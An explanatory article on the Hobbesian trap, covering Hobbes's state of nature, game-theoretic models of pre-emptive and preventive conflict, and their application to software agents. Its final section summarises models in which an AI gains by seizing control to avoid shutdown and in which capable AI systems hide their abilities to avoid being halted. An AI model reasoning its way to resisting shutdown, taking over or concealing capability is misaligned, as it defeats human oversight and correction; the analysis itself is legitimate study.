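# The Hobbesian trap among AI agents: how agents that share an environment frustrate one another without malice

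## Hobbes's argument and the agents it assumes

A Hobbesian trap is a situation in which agents that would prefer peace attack or obstruct one another because each fears that the other will do so first. In the standard example, an armed homeowner surprises an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each can see that the other might shoot out of fright, which gives each a reason to fire first. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave this reasoning its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote during the English Civil War. He wanted to show what life would be like without a common authority that makes or enforces rules, a condition later writers call the state of nature. Economists and political scientists have since used the argument to explain arms races and pre-emptive wars.

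Computer scientists have applied Hobbes's argument to multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots act in one environment, each with its own information and often its own goal. Examples include delivery robots in a warehouse, bidding software in a market, and language models that edit the same files. No agent controls the others, and often nobody has decided which should give way. If Hobbes was right about people, such agents could frustrate one another badly even though nobody built them to do harm. The words "want" and "fear" apply to them in a limited sense. An agent "wants" an outcome if that outcome scores higher on its objective than the alternatives, and it "fears" an attack if it assigns the attack some probability and acts accordingly.

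### From equality to war

Hobbes begins the argument of chapter 13 with the claim that people are roughly equal in the danger they pose to one another. He grants that they differ in strength and wit, but argues that the differences are never large enough to make anyone safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or with the help of allies.

Hobbes argues that equal ability produces equal hope. Someone about as capable as his neighbour has about as much reason to expect to get what he wants, and so no reason to give way. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, stresses that this hope rests on a correct estimate of one's own chances, not on vanity.

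Hobbes next introduces a scarce good. "If any two men desire the same thing, which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy", he writes, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. They mostly seek survival and sometimes only pleasure. In his example, a farmer who plants, sows and builds can expect others to join forces and take his crop, and perhaps his liberty or his life. Once the invaders hold the farm, they face the same danger from the next party.

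The argument then moves from goods to beliefs. Even if the farmer has never met a robber, he can work out what somebody in need might do, and the resulting distrust, which Hobbes calls "diffidence", makes waiting dangerous. Hobbes concludes that there is "no way for any man to secure himself so reasonable as anticipation", which means mastering other people by force or trickery until no power remains that could threaten him. He does not treat this as wickedness, because it is "no more than his own conservation requireth".

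Hobbes then adds that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others, who would otherwise be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", cannot survive by defence alone and must expand too. Commentators call the first group dominators and the second moderates. Eggers and, later, Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, point out that Hobbes derives the need to strike first before he mentions dominators. In his argument, then, dominators make the war worse but are not needed to cause it. Eggers adds that Hobbes introduces them with the word "also", which marks them as one more reason to strike first.

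Hobbes then names three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people invade for gain; diffidence, which makes them invade for safety; and glory, which makes them invade for reputation. Competition doesn't require ill will, since two people can need the same well without disliking each other. Diffidence doesn't either, since people may attack only because of what they guess someone else may do. Glory comes closest to malice, because it makes people fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Scholars disagree about how much glory contributes to war. Schaefer and Sohn find it at work even in modest people, who resent contempt and also know that a reputation for weakness invites attack. Eggers thinks that competition and anticipation are enough to cause war and that glory only makes it worse. This disagreement matters for software because an ordinary program has no pride to hurt,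 so Hobbes's argument would not apply to it if the war depended on glory.

Hobbes uses "war" to mean a "known disposition" to fight, which lasts as long as nobody has assurance to the contrary. He compares it to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than one or two showers. Two neighbours who never exchange a blow are at war if each knows that the other would attack given the chance. Most of the damage then comes from work that people don't do. Nobody farms, builds or ships goods, because nobody can count on keeping the result, and life becomes "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Counting attacks would therefore miss the work that agents never began and the effort they spent on guarding.

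As evidence, Hobbes asks the reader to consider his own habits. The reader arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night and locks his chests at home, even though his country has laws and officers. Kings, who have no one above them, keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Hobbes does not believe that the condition of war ever held over the whole world.

In chapter 14, Hobbes defines the "right of nature" as each person's liberty to do whatever he judges fittest to preserve himself. Since anything might turn out useful in war, "every man has a right to every thing, even to one another's body". Everyone therefore has equal rights of action, but nobody has a claim that others must respect, and each person owns only what he can get and keep. Hobbes argues that the rational way out is for a person to give up his right to all things when others are willing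 to do the same. He should keep it when they are not, because disarming alone would "expose himself to prey". Hobbes doubts that promises can secure this, since he thinks nothing breaks more easily than a man's word, so he proposes a sovereign with the power to punish.

### Three games

Game theorists have tried to state precisely this conditional advice to disarm if the others do. In game theory, a game is a set of choices whose results depend on what everyone chooses. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only his own. Suppose two neighbours can each keep the peace (cooperate) or raid the other (defect). In the table, the first number is the first player's payoff and the second is the second player's. The figures for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt come from *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis on Hobbes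 and machine learning. Those for chicken are one of many possible illustrations.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the first cooperates | Only the second cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt (assurance game) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by raiding, whatever the neighbour does. A raider gets 4 instead of 3 if the neighbour keeps the peace, and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour raids. Mutual raiding is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each player 1, whereas mutual peace would give each 3.

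The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. In this version, a player does best to keep the peace with a peaceful neighbour (a payoff of 4, against 3 for raiding) and to raid a neighbour who raids (1 against 0). Peace and war are both equilibria, so a player's best choice depends on how likely he thinks his neighbour is to keep the peace. If he puts that probability at *p*, keeping the peace yields 4*p* on average and raiding yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 1/2, so a player who is less than half sure of his neighbour should raid, even though he would much prefer mutual peace.

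In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. Leaving aside equilibria in which players choose at random, there are two, and in each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The payoffs don't determine which driver swerves.

Long separates the motives with two subtractions:

- fear = (payoff when both defect) − (payoff for cooperating alone)
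- greed = (payoff for defecting alone) − (payoff when both cooperate)

In the prisoner's dilemma, fear and greed are both 1, so a player has two reasons to defect. In the stag hunt, fear is 1 and greed is −1, so fear is the only reason to defect. With the chicken payoffs, greed is 1 and fear is −1, so the only reason is greed.

### Which game did Hobbes describe?

For a long time, scholars usually read Hobbes's state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma. As Schaefer and Sohn recount, John Rawls called it the "classical example" of one, and David Gauthier compared Hobbes's predicament to that of states that would all gain from disarming. The great merit of this reading is that war follows with certainty. But it also implies that people would raid a neighbour they knew to be peaceful, which Hobbes's moderates would not do. Worse, a player's beliefs about his neighbour make no difference in a prisoner's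 dilemma, so the reading leaves no role for diffidence, to which Hobbes gives so much weight. Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton tried the repeated version of the game, in which a raid today may hurt the raider tomorrow. If the game repeats without end, both peace and war are possible, so it predicts neither.

In *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, Moehler (2009) argued that the state of nature is best modeled as a stag hunt, which is also called an assurance game. His argument relies on two of Hobbes's laws of nature. The second law tells people to lay down their right to everything if others will, and the third tells them to keep their agreements. On Moehler's reading, people in the state of nature face only the problem behind the second law. They all want to leave but lack the assurance that others will too. Cheating on agreements becomes a problem only after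 they have formed a society. Moehler's payoffs are 4 for mutual peace, 3 for a lone attack, 0 for mutual attack and −2 for the lone peacemaker, who fares worse than in Long's version. With these payoffs, peace is worth the risk only to someone who is at least two-thirds sure that the other side will choose it too.

Schaefer and Sohn agree that trust is the central problem but think the assurance game is too optimistic. Peace is one of its equilibria, so the game cannot establish that war is inevitable, as Hobbes set out to prove. It also has the players choose simultaneously and without communicating, whereas real people talk, signal and take turns. Finally, it leaves out the dominators, who plainly appear in Hobbes's text.

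Eggers answers the complaint about inevitability by appealing to the fear of death. A person who keeps the peace while the other attacks may die. Someone who dreads death above everything will therefore attack, because they choose the action whose worst result is least bad (game theorists call this maximin). War then comes even between two people who would both have preferred peace. The answer works only for players who are this cautious.

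*Why We Can't All Just Get Along* (Dodds and Shoemaker 2002) proposes a mixture of dominators, who play as if in a prisoner's dilemma, and moderates, who play as if in an assurance game. When a moderate meets a dominator, they are in an "assurance dilemma", in which the dominator attacks whatever happens and the moderate therefore does better to attack too. Eggers adopts this mixture and adds the quarrel over goods that comes before any distrust. If two people each need the only ration to stay alive, no peaceful outcome exists and one gains exactly what the other loses. If two moderates merely want the ration, they are playing chicken, since each would rather go without than fight. Gabriella Slomp and Manfredi La Manna had interpreted anticipation itself as a game of chicken. Eggers objects that a chicken player who expects an attack would rather submit than fight back, while for Hobbes an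 expected attack is the clearest case for striking first.

The mixed reading seems to fit the chapter as a whole best, and the assurance game seems to fit the passage on anticipation best. No single payoff table can describe both a fight over the last ration and a pre-emptive strike between neighbours who have enough to eat.

The remedy depends on which game the agents are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, as Moehler argues, an outside authority has to change the payoffs, usually by punishment, until cooperating is the better choice. In an assurance game the payoffs can stay as they are, and the authority only has to convince each side that the other will disarm. An engineer who mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game may give agents reliable information about their partners' intentions, which won't deter those that gain by exploiting a peaceful partner. The opposite mistake leads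 to fines, a clumsy remedy for agents that only needed the information.

### Programs in the place of people

Long's thesis makes an unusually explicit case that software agents are the kind of agent Hobbes described. Long draws six premises from Hobbes. Two are about the universe: everything is matter in motion, and every event has a material cause. Four are about people: no moral rule overrides self-preservation, people rationally pursue their own interest, they are individuals before they are members of any group, and they are roughly equal.

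Computers meet the first two conditions by construction. For the other four, Long considers a particular kind of program, the Q-learner, which keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. It mostly takes the action with the highest score, and adjusts the score after each reward. Harm to a neighbour affects the table only if it lowers the program's own reward. Copies of one program are equal in a stricter sense than any two people, because they share the same decision procedure and possible actions and differ only in position and past experience. They also have no natural ties, such as the parental authority that Hobbes had to argue away. Long concludes that one should expect Hobbesian distrust among such agents, and he built a simulated contest over territory to test this.

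The comparison works well for Q-learners that each collect their own reward. It becomes weaker as agents differ more from these learners, and it has at least three weak points.

Hobbes took human desires as he found them, but designers choose the goals of AI agents. Long describes self-regarding reward only as the "standard case". A programmer can instead reward every agent for the group's total, so that no agent gains at another's expense. Whoever controls all the agents can avoid the conflict this way, but the option isn't available when the agents belong to rival firms or serve customers who want the same appointment. Even with a common goal, two robots can still meet head-on in a narrow aisle.

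The assumption that agents care about survival is harder to apply to AI. Hobbes grounds the right of nature in self-preservation, and Eggers's maximin argument needs a loss as bad as death. A program need not value its own continuation. It may still protect it as a means, because a stopped program can't finish its tasks, but for many agents the worst a rival can do is cause a delay. With Moehler's payoff of −2 for the lone peacemaker, an agent needs to be two-thirds sure that its partner will keep the peace before it does the same. If the payoff is −20, it needs to be about 95 per cent sure, and if it is −0.5, one-third is enough. Agents with less to lose therefore have less reason to strike first. Hobbes's account of quarrels over goods applies better to AI agents, since he allowed from the start that people sometimes fight over mere pleasure.

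Long wrote in 2019 that computers have "no equivalent to conscience", but developers now train language models on human writing and then towards conduct that people approve of. An agent built on such a model may well share, take turns or apologise even when its task doesn't reward it for doing so. This weakens Long's comparison more than Hobbes's argument, because the people Hobbes described had norms too. They knew that they ought to seek peace, yet they locked their chests against their own servants. Human writing is also full of suspicion and pre-emptive war. Experiments are needed to show how far trained habits hold up when agents compete for something, and the results may well differ from model to model.

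A defender of the analogy can reply mainly that Long claimed more than he needed. The argument doesn't depend on materialism, since two immaterial agents that wanted the same thing would be in the same position as two robots. Nor does it require copies to be strictly equal. Moehler, in later work on Hobbesian theories of morality, asks only for agents that pursue their own interests and are close enough in power to threaten one another when no social order restrains them. Programs can easily meet this condition, since a small script can lock a file that a far more capable system needs. Eggers also shows that the goods need not be scarce everywhere, and that shortages in some places or at some times are enough.

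That leaves equal freedom to act, some scarcity, and uncertainty about what the others will do. Software agents can meet all three conditions without a survival instinct or dislike of anyone. These conditions make trouble possible but not certain, because in an assurance game the peaceful outcome is also stable once the players reach it.

### Collision, suspicion and exhaustion

"Conflict between agents" covers at least three different failures, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

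A collision happens when two agents use the same resource or space at once, regardless of what they believe about each other's motives. Two robots that are each convinced the other means no harm still block each other in the aisle. The closest model in game theory is chicken, and the agents lack a rule about who goes first.

The Hobbesian trap, strictly speaking, is conflict caused by suspicion. An agent attacks, hoards or shuts others out because it expects them to do the same, though it would have behaved peacefully if it had expected them to. This can happen even when there is plenty for everyone. The closest game is the stag hunt, in that the agents lack assurance that the others will cooperate. A right-of-way rule doesn't provide that assurance if no agent believes the others will follow it.

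Agents can also exhaust a shared stock without blocking one another or fearing attack. If several boats fish the same lake and each takes slightly more than its share of the fish that are replaced by breeding, the lake will be empty after some seasons. Whatever the others take, a boat gains more from catching an extra fish than it loses from its own part of the later shortage, so the situation has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Being assured of the others' good intentions does not remove this incentive, so something else has to limit the total catch.

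The failures can also make one another worse. Eggers describes a cycle in which shortage leads to violence, violence discourages people from producing anything, and the lower output worsens the shortage. A similar cycle could occur in software on a small scale. An agent that has lost work because another program overwrote its file has some reason to lock the next file early and hold it longer than it needs to. The other program, finding that file locked, then has some reason to do the same.

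## Theory: how fear leads agents that prefer peace to strike first

The example of the armed homeowner and the armed burglar comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where the American economist Thomas Schelling used it to explain how the reciprocal fear of surprise attack builds on itself. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) quotes the passage in which the burglar "may think that I think he wants to shoot", and so on without end. Each further guess gives one of them another reason to fire early, although neither man's wishes have changed.

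Hobbes reached a similar conclusion but didn't say how much suspicion it takes. Most neighbours are a little unsure of each other and never fight, so a theory of the trap has to explain when small doubts escalate. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) summarises Schelling's formal model of this. In the model, either side may attack by mistake after a false alarm. Each side knows the other might, so each has slightly more reason to attack first, which gives the other more reason too. The same mechanism can cause a bank run. A depositor who doesn't need her money today will still withdraw it if she expects others to withdraw theirs, so a small chance that some of them need cash can start the run.

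Baliga and Sjöström argue that rational players who prefer peace can still end up fighting when each is almost, but not quite, sure that the other prefers peace too. They are replying to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described arms races as a stag hunt in 1978 and thought that irrationality must drive them, since it is hard to see why rational players would fight if both know that both prefer peace.

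### The conflict game

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) describes a game in which two players simultaneously choose, just once, whether to strike or wait. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −d |
| Strike | m − c | −c |

A player who strikes while the other waits gains m (µ in their papers), which they treat as the measure of greed. A player who waits while the other strikes loses d, the measure of fear. They assume that d is larger than m because fighting destroys value, so the victim loses more than the attacker gains. Attacking also has a cost c, whatever the other player does. This includes anything that makes attacking expensive or unpleasant for that player, from money and equipment to conscience and politics. For a software agent, it might be the penalty an operator attaches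 to interfering with other programs. Both players know m and d. Each knows his own c but not the other's, only how c is distributed among the players he might meet.

Suppose a player believes that the other will strike with probability p. Waiting then yields −pd on average. Striking yields (1 − p)m − c, since the gain comes only if the other waits while the cost comes either way. Striking is at least as good as waiting if (1 − p)m − c ≥ −pd, which rearranges to:

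c ≤ m + (d − m)p

Players with a cost below m, Hobbes's dominators, strike whatever they expect the other player to do, because they gain by attacking even a peaceful neighbour. Players with a cost above d never strike. Players in between, like Hobbes's moderates, want to do what the other player does, and their decision depends on p.

Let m = 1 and d = 5, so that a player strikes if c ≤ 1 + 4p. Suppose a population's costs are spread evenly from 0.8 to 4.8. The 5 per cent with costs below 1 strike whatever p is. Everyone else can work this out, so p is at least 0.05 and the threshold rises to 1.2. Players with costs between 1 and 1.2, another 5 per cent, then strike too. With p at 0.10, the threshold is 1.4, and so on. In a second population, costs are spread evenly from 0.8 to 8.8, and 2.5 per cent strike whatever p is.

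| Round of reasoning | Share that strikes, costs 0.8 to 4.8 | Share that strikes, costs 0.8 to 8.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.75% |
| 3 | 15% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 20% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 100% | 5% |

The outcomes differ because the two populations have different shares of players with costs close to the threshold. Each extra percentage point of expected attacks raises the threshold by 0.04. In the first population, a band of costs that wide contains 1 per cent of the players, so each extra point of expected attacks leads another 1 per cent to attack. In the second, it contains half a per cent, so each round adds half as many attacks as the round before, and attacks level off at 5 per cent.

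In the first population, every player ends up striking, even those who lose 4.7 by attacking, which is nearly as bad as being attacked. The average loss is 2.8 per player, and it would have been zero if both sides had waited. 95 per cent of players would have waited if they had been certain that the other player would too.

### When the spiral runs to the end

F(c) is the share of players whose cost is c or less. If everyone expects a share p to strike, then a share F(m + (d − m)p) will want to strike. If that share is greater than p for every p below 1, the spiral spreads to the whole population. Otherwise it stops at the lowest p that equals the share who want to strike.

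For evenly spread costs, this requires the lowest cost to be below m, so that somebody strikes regardless, and the highest to be no more than d, so that nobody always refuses. The number of players who strike regardless hardly affects whether the spiral reaches everyone. If costs ran from 0.99 to 4.99, only a quarter of one per cent of players would strike regardless, but the spiral would still reach everyone after 400 rounds.

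Baliga and Sjöström prove a more general version for costs that start at zero. If F(c) is at least c/d at every cost c, which they call the multiplier condition, then everyone strikes in the only equilibrium, however small m is. The condition holds when low costs are at least as common as high ones. It fails when low-cost players are rare enough. A player can then accept the small risk of meeting one, so if m is small, an equilibrium exists in which some players wait. Everyone striking is also an equilibrium as long as nobody's cost exceeds d, so the players may still all strike.

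This leaves several ways out of the trap, one of which is for costs to cluster. Suppose 5 per cent of players strike regardless and the other 95 per cent all have a cost of 3. The threshold rises to 1.2 and stops there, because nobody has a cost just above 1. The 95 per cent would need to expect an attack half the time before they joined in. The political scientist Andrew Kydd's earlier model contained no contagion when greedy states were rare, because it had only two kinds of state, greedy and security-seeking. A group of near-identical programs may therefore be safer than a mixed one, provided each program knows what the others are.

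Baliga and Sjöström note that contagion also cannot occur when one player's cost is public, because the spiral requires distrust on both sides. Suppose everyone can see player B's cost in the first population above. If it is above 1.2, which happens 90 per cent of the time, B is willing to wait despite the 5 per cent risk that A is a dominator. A knows this and also waits, unless A is a dominator. Peace becomes possible in about 85 per cent of meetings, up from none.

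The calculation also assumes that players reason many steps deep and trust each other to do the same. If everyone stopped after three rounds of reasoning, 15 per cent would strike instead of 100. But experience could replace reasoning if players who met attackers 5 per cent of the time became readier to strike, so that others met more attackers too. Experiments are needed to show how far real players go, and a simulation by Kuusela and Roy and laboratory games with people both provide relevant evidence.

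Finally, the trap needs an advantage from striking first. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, derive m and d from a war over a prize worth 1. If two equally strong sides both attack, each wins half the time. A lone attacker wins with probability 0.5 + θ, and each side loses φ in a war, on top of the private cost c. If the sides value the prize in proportion to its size, d equals θ and m equals θ − φ. When θ is zero, the threshold for striking is −φ(1 − p), which is never above zero, so attacking isn't worthwhile however strongly a side suspects the other will attack. A designer who removes the advantage of striking first therefore doesn't have to make agents trust one another.

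### When fear keeps the peace

All of this depends on d being larger than m. The threshold m + (d − m)p then rises with p, so one player's aggression encourages the other's, and economists call the two actions strategic complements. If m is larger than d, the threshold falls as p rises, so one player's aggression discourages the other's, and the actions are strategic substitutes. This is the situation in chicken, where a driver who expects the other to go straight has good reason to swerve.

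If we swap the values of m and d in the example, so that m = 5 and d = 1, and spread costs from 0.8 to 8.8, a player strikes if c ≤ 5 − 4p. If nobody feared an attack, 52.5 per cent would strike. If players expected that, only 26 per cent would strike, and if they expected 26 per cent, 39 per cent would. The share keeps swinging by smaller amounts until it settles at 35 per cent. Uncertainty about the other player, which Baliga and Sjöström describe as holding greed in check, has cut the number of attacks by a third, because greedy players worry that the other player is greedy too and will also strike.

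Whether to show toughness therefore depends on the opponent, because it provokes a frightened one and deters an opportunist. Making conflict more damaging can also backfire. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a bargaining game in which each side may seize disputed land and dare the other to fight for it. The more both sides dread a fight, the more land each will give up to avoid one, so seizing land becomes more attractive and a clash can become more likely. They use this to explain why the nuclear powers challenged each other so often during the Cold War. The result depends on the victim having a chance to back down. They point out that where surprise attacks lead straight to war, actions can be strategic complements even when conflict is very damaging, so fear of attack again makes each side more likely to attack.

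### Talk, restraint and provocation

Players who don't know each other's intentions could tell each other. The obvious objection is that a dominator would lie. Every player is better off if the other waits, whatever he plans to do himself, so every player has a reason to send the most reassuring message. If they all send the same message, it carries no information about what any of them will do.

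Baliga and Sjöström found a way round this objection. Before acting, both players say either "hawk" or "dove". What they say doesn't directly affect their payoffs and binds neither of them. The players fall into three groups by how averse they are to striking. The very tough, who include all the dominators, are the least averse, and they say "dove" and then strike. The fairly tough are in between and say "hawk". The peaceable are the most averse, and they say "dove" and mean it. Two players who both say "hawk" leave each other alone, because each then knows that the other is not a dominator. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both strike.

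Saying "hawk" looks like a strange way to seek peace, since it leads to a fight with almost everyone. It does remove all doubt about what will happen next, and the fairly tough value that more than the others do. Write L and H for the lowest and highest costs in the fairly tough group. A player at L must gain exactly as much from saying "hawk" as from posing as a dove and striking:

[F(H) − F(L)] L = [1 − F(H)] m

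The left side is the cost he saves by making peace with other fairly tough players. The right side is what he would gain by surprising the peaceable. A player at H must be indifferent between saying "hawk" and behaving as a sincere dove, which gives:

[1 − 2(F(H) − F(L))] H = F(L) d

Suppose d is 5, costs are spread evenly from 0 to 4.8, and m is very small, at 0.01. Without talk, everyone strikes. With talk, the two equations give an L of about 0.79 and an H of about 0.84. Roughly 16 per cent of players are then very tough, 1 per cent fairly tough and 83 per cent peaceable, and 68 per cent of meetings end in peace. The few fairly tough players matter because they would have been the next to join the spiral. Since they are no longer among the doves, the threshold for striking after two friendly messages stops at 0.84, where the peaceable begin.

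Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of peace can come as close to certainty as one likes if m is small enough. The example suggests that m must be very small, since talk still failed in nearly a third of meetings when only about 0.2 per cent of players were dominators. With m = 1, as in the earlier example, the two equations have no solution, so this kind of talk can't work. Even when it can work, it may not, because there is also an equilibrium in which players ignore all messages. Talk also can't repair a faulty alarm system or stop players who would attack a peaceful neighbour anyway.

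History has examples of both sincere and insincere doves. In 1912, Britain sincerely tried to head off a naval race with Germany through friendly talks, and Germany responded with a hawkish stance. In 1935, Hitler signed an agreement limiting Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, without intending to keep it.

A player can reassure the other more effectively by giving up the ability to strike than by talking. In a model that Baliga and Sjöström adapt from Kydd, players first decide whether to mobilise, and only those who have mobilised can attack, so staying unmobilised commits a player not to attack. If dominators are rare enough, the players with the highest costs risk staying unmobilised, and they get peace unless they meet a dominator. A software agent might similarly give up its permission to change a neighbour's files, provided that the neighbour can check that it has done so.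 A binding treaty works better still. If a mediator proposes one that takes effect only when both sides sign, and refusal means war, then in this model it is an equilibrium for every player to sign, including dominators.

Messages from outsiders can also do harm. Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist from A's side who enjoys conflict, knows A's cost and makes one public statement before the players act. Their real-world example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000. The extremist wants A to strike but doesn't want B to, so he provokes B only when this will make A strike. B understands this, so when he sees a provocation, he concludes that A is about to strike and strikes unless his own cost is above d. A strikes because he expects that reaction.

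In the peaceful population above, with m = 1, d = 5 and costs from 0.8 to 8.8, 90 per cent of meetings end peacefully when there is no extremist. With an extremist present, the same equations give about 67 per cent. After a provocation, B strikes with a probability of 52 per cent, up from 5 per cent. Silence isn't entirely reassuring either, because an extremist also keeps quiet when A is so aggressive that A needs no encouragement. Baliga and Sjöström compare this silence to Conan Doyle's dog that did not bark. Neither player can safely ignore the extremist alone, because each expects the other to react.

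Openness about weapons, as opposed to intentions, can also start a fight. Baliga and Sjöström consider a small country that does not know whether its stronger neighbour is fearful or greedy. A fearful neighbour attacks if it thinks the country is probably armed, and a greedy one attacks if it thinks the country is probably unarmed. Suppose the fearful type attacks when it puts the chance of weapons above 60 per cent, and the greedy type when it puts the chance below 30 per cent. If the neighbour puts the chance at 40 per cent, it will not attack, whichever type it is. But if inspectors reveal that the country is armed, a fearful neighbour will attack, and if they reveal that it is unarmed, a greedy one will.

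### Attacking before power shifts

The players described so far strike because they fear an immediate attack, but players may also strike because they fear becoming weaker later. Baliga and Sjöström call the first case pre-emptive war and the second preventive war. A preventive war can break out even when the players know everything about each other and gain no advantage from going first. Baliga and Sjöström credit this analysis to the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell.

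Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 10. A would win a fight now with probability 0.7, but a later fight, after B has grown stronger, with probability only 0.4. Each side loses 1 in any fight. Attacking now gives A an average of 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If A waits, B can later demand at least what it would get by fighting, which is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. That leaves A at most 5, so A attacks.

With fighting costs of 2 each, A gets 5 by attacking now. If A waits, B could get only 4 by fighting later, so A may get as much as 6 and peace is possible. In general, A attacks if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, exceeds the two sides' combined fighting costs. Here the fall is worth 3, so A attacks if the combined costs are 2, but peace is possible if they are 4.

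The war in the low-damage case is wasteful, because both sides would do better if B could promise to leave A 6.5 for ever. A would have 6.5 instead of the 6 it gets from fighting, and B would have 3.5 instead of the 2 it gets from an immediate war. B would make that promise today, but once it has become stronger it can get 5 by fighting, so A has no reason to believe that B will settle for 3.5. A large transfer in advance would help, if B could make one. In the full model of Baliga and Sjöström the prize is a stream of benefits that lasts indefinitely. They find that for very patient players almost any foreseeable shift in power rules out lasting peace, because a fight does its damage once while the winner keeps the prize for good.

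Appeasing a rival has a related weakness, because the concession can make the rival stronger. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid the Danes to go away. In their example, the prize is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 in a war, and B's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the share of the prize it already holds. B starts with a tenth. To avoid a war, A would let B hold up to 0.64 of the prize, and B would at first prefer any share above 0.44 to fighting. But if B held half the prize, its chance of winning would rise to 0.7. Fighting would then be worth 0.6 to B, so it would demand more. B would need two-thirds of the prize to stay satisfied, and A would rather fight than give up that much. Handing over the share in small instalments can sometimes avoid the war, if B can at least commit to keeping the peace for one period at a time.

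### Models of conflict between people and AI

Several writers have applied these ideas to people and advanced AI systems. The players are badly matched in speed and kind, but each may be able to disable the other, and their relative strength may change quickly. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would gain by seizing control from people who might switch it off. The AI earns a reward of 1 at each step while it runs. It counts a reward one step later as worth γ times as much, with γ below 1, so a γ close to 1 means a patient AI. At each step, people shut it down with probability s. Staying under human control is then worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)). Taking over costs C once but removes the risk, and is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. Takeover pays if C is less than:

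γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − s))

With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, this limit is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would give up the reward of nearly 49 steps to remove the risk. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, the limit is about 3.7. With γ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk, it is negative, because the AI cares too little about the future to give up any reward to remove the risk.

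These figures depend heavily on Saklakov's assumption that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability w and that failure means shutdown. Even a free attempt is then worth only 99w to the patient AI, against 50.25 for staying put, so it shouldn't try unless its chance of success is above about 51 per cent. An AI that isn't sure it can overpower its operators therefore has a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on its values.

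The model also assumes that the risk of shutdown is the same whatever the AI does. If people switched off only systems that resisted, a cooperative AI would face no risk, and staying under control would be worth 100, more than even a free takeover. But people may find it hard to make such a promise believable, and they want an off-switch partly for systems that cooperate but turn out to be faulty. For the same patient AI, a free and certain takeover becomes attractive once the risk of shutdown passes roughly 1 in 10,000 per step.

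Saklakov then adds people's response to the model. They can trust the AI or shut it down first, and both sides know each other's incentives. If the AI would gain from a takeover, people will shut it down first, so Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists. Trust and cooperation can last if the AI would lose from a takeover. This second result is nearly true by definition, since Saklakov represents an AI that shares human values as one that would lose enormously from confrontation.

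Saklakov also claims that people will attack an AI they merely suspect of being hostile. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it assumes that nobody has to guess. The conflict game suits the question better. Its rule, rearranged, is that a player strikes once p reaches (c − m)/(d − m). With m = 1, c = 2 and d = 5, people would strike first only if they thought an attack at least 25 per cent likely. If d, the loss from an AI attack, were 101, a 1 per cent suspicion would be enough. So the claim may well hold for people who think an AI attack would be catastrophic, but fail for those who expect limited losses. For conflicts among several AIs, Saklakov offers only a conjecture that one system with something to gain from a takeover could draw in all the rest.

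Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that mutual need cannot keep the peace between people and AI systems if the AI systems come to need people less. In the model, the two sides divide one unit of resources. Without people's cooperation, an AI produces only a fraction θ of what it could produce with it, so θ measures the AI's independence (and is unrelated to the first-strike advantage above). An AI that doesn't care about people will give up at most a fraction 1 − θ of the resources in exchange for their help. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a quarter of them to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade can provide that only while θ is below 0.75, and only if a quarter is also enough to keep human workers and institutions going. The most an AI will give up depends on how much of its output still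 requires people's cooperation, not directly on how capable it is.

People have another kind of leverage if they can make the AI worse off when talks fail. Mohseni expects this leverage to shrink too, relative to what the AI can produce. Once people have lost both kinds, only an AI that cares about them would leave them as well off as before.

Mohseni's argument is mostly about the terms of peace, which can still leave people poorer than they were before AI. When power is shifting, it also becomes an argument about conflict. In a two-period version, people can halt the development of more independent AI while they still have the means. They do so whenever they expect the later bargain to give them less than the present one, even if both sides would gain from some other bargain that a stronger AI cannot credibly promise to honour. A faces the same problem in the dispute over the prize of 10.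 The AI, in turn, has an incentive to look weak. Mohseni finds that if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, and systems lose little by hiding their ability, capable systems hide it whether or not they mean well. People could not then treat concealment as proof of bad intent.

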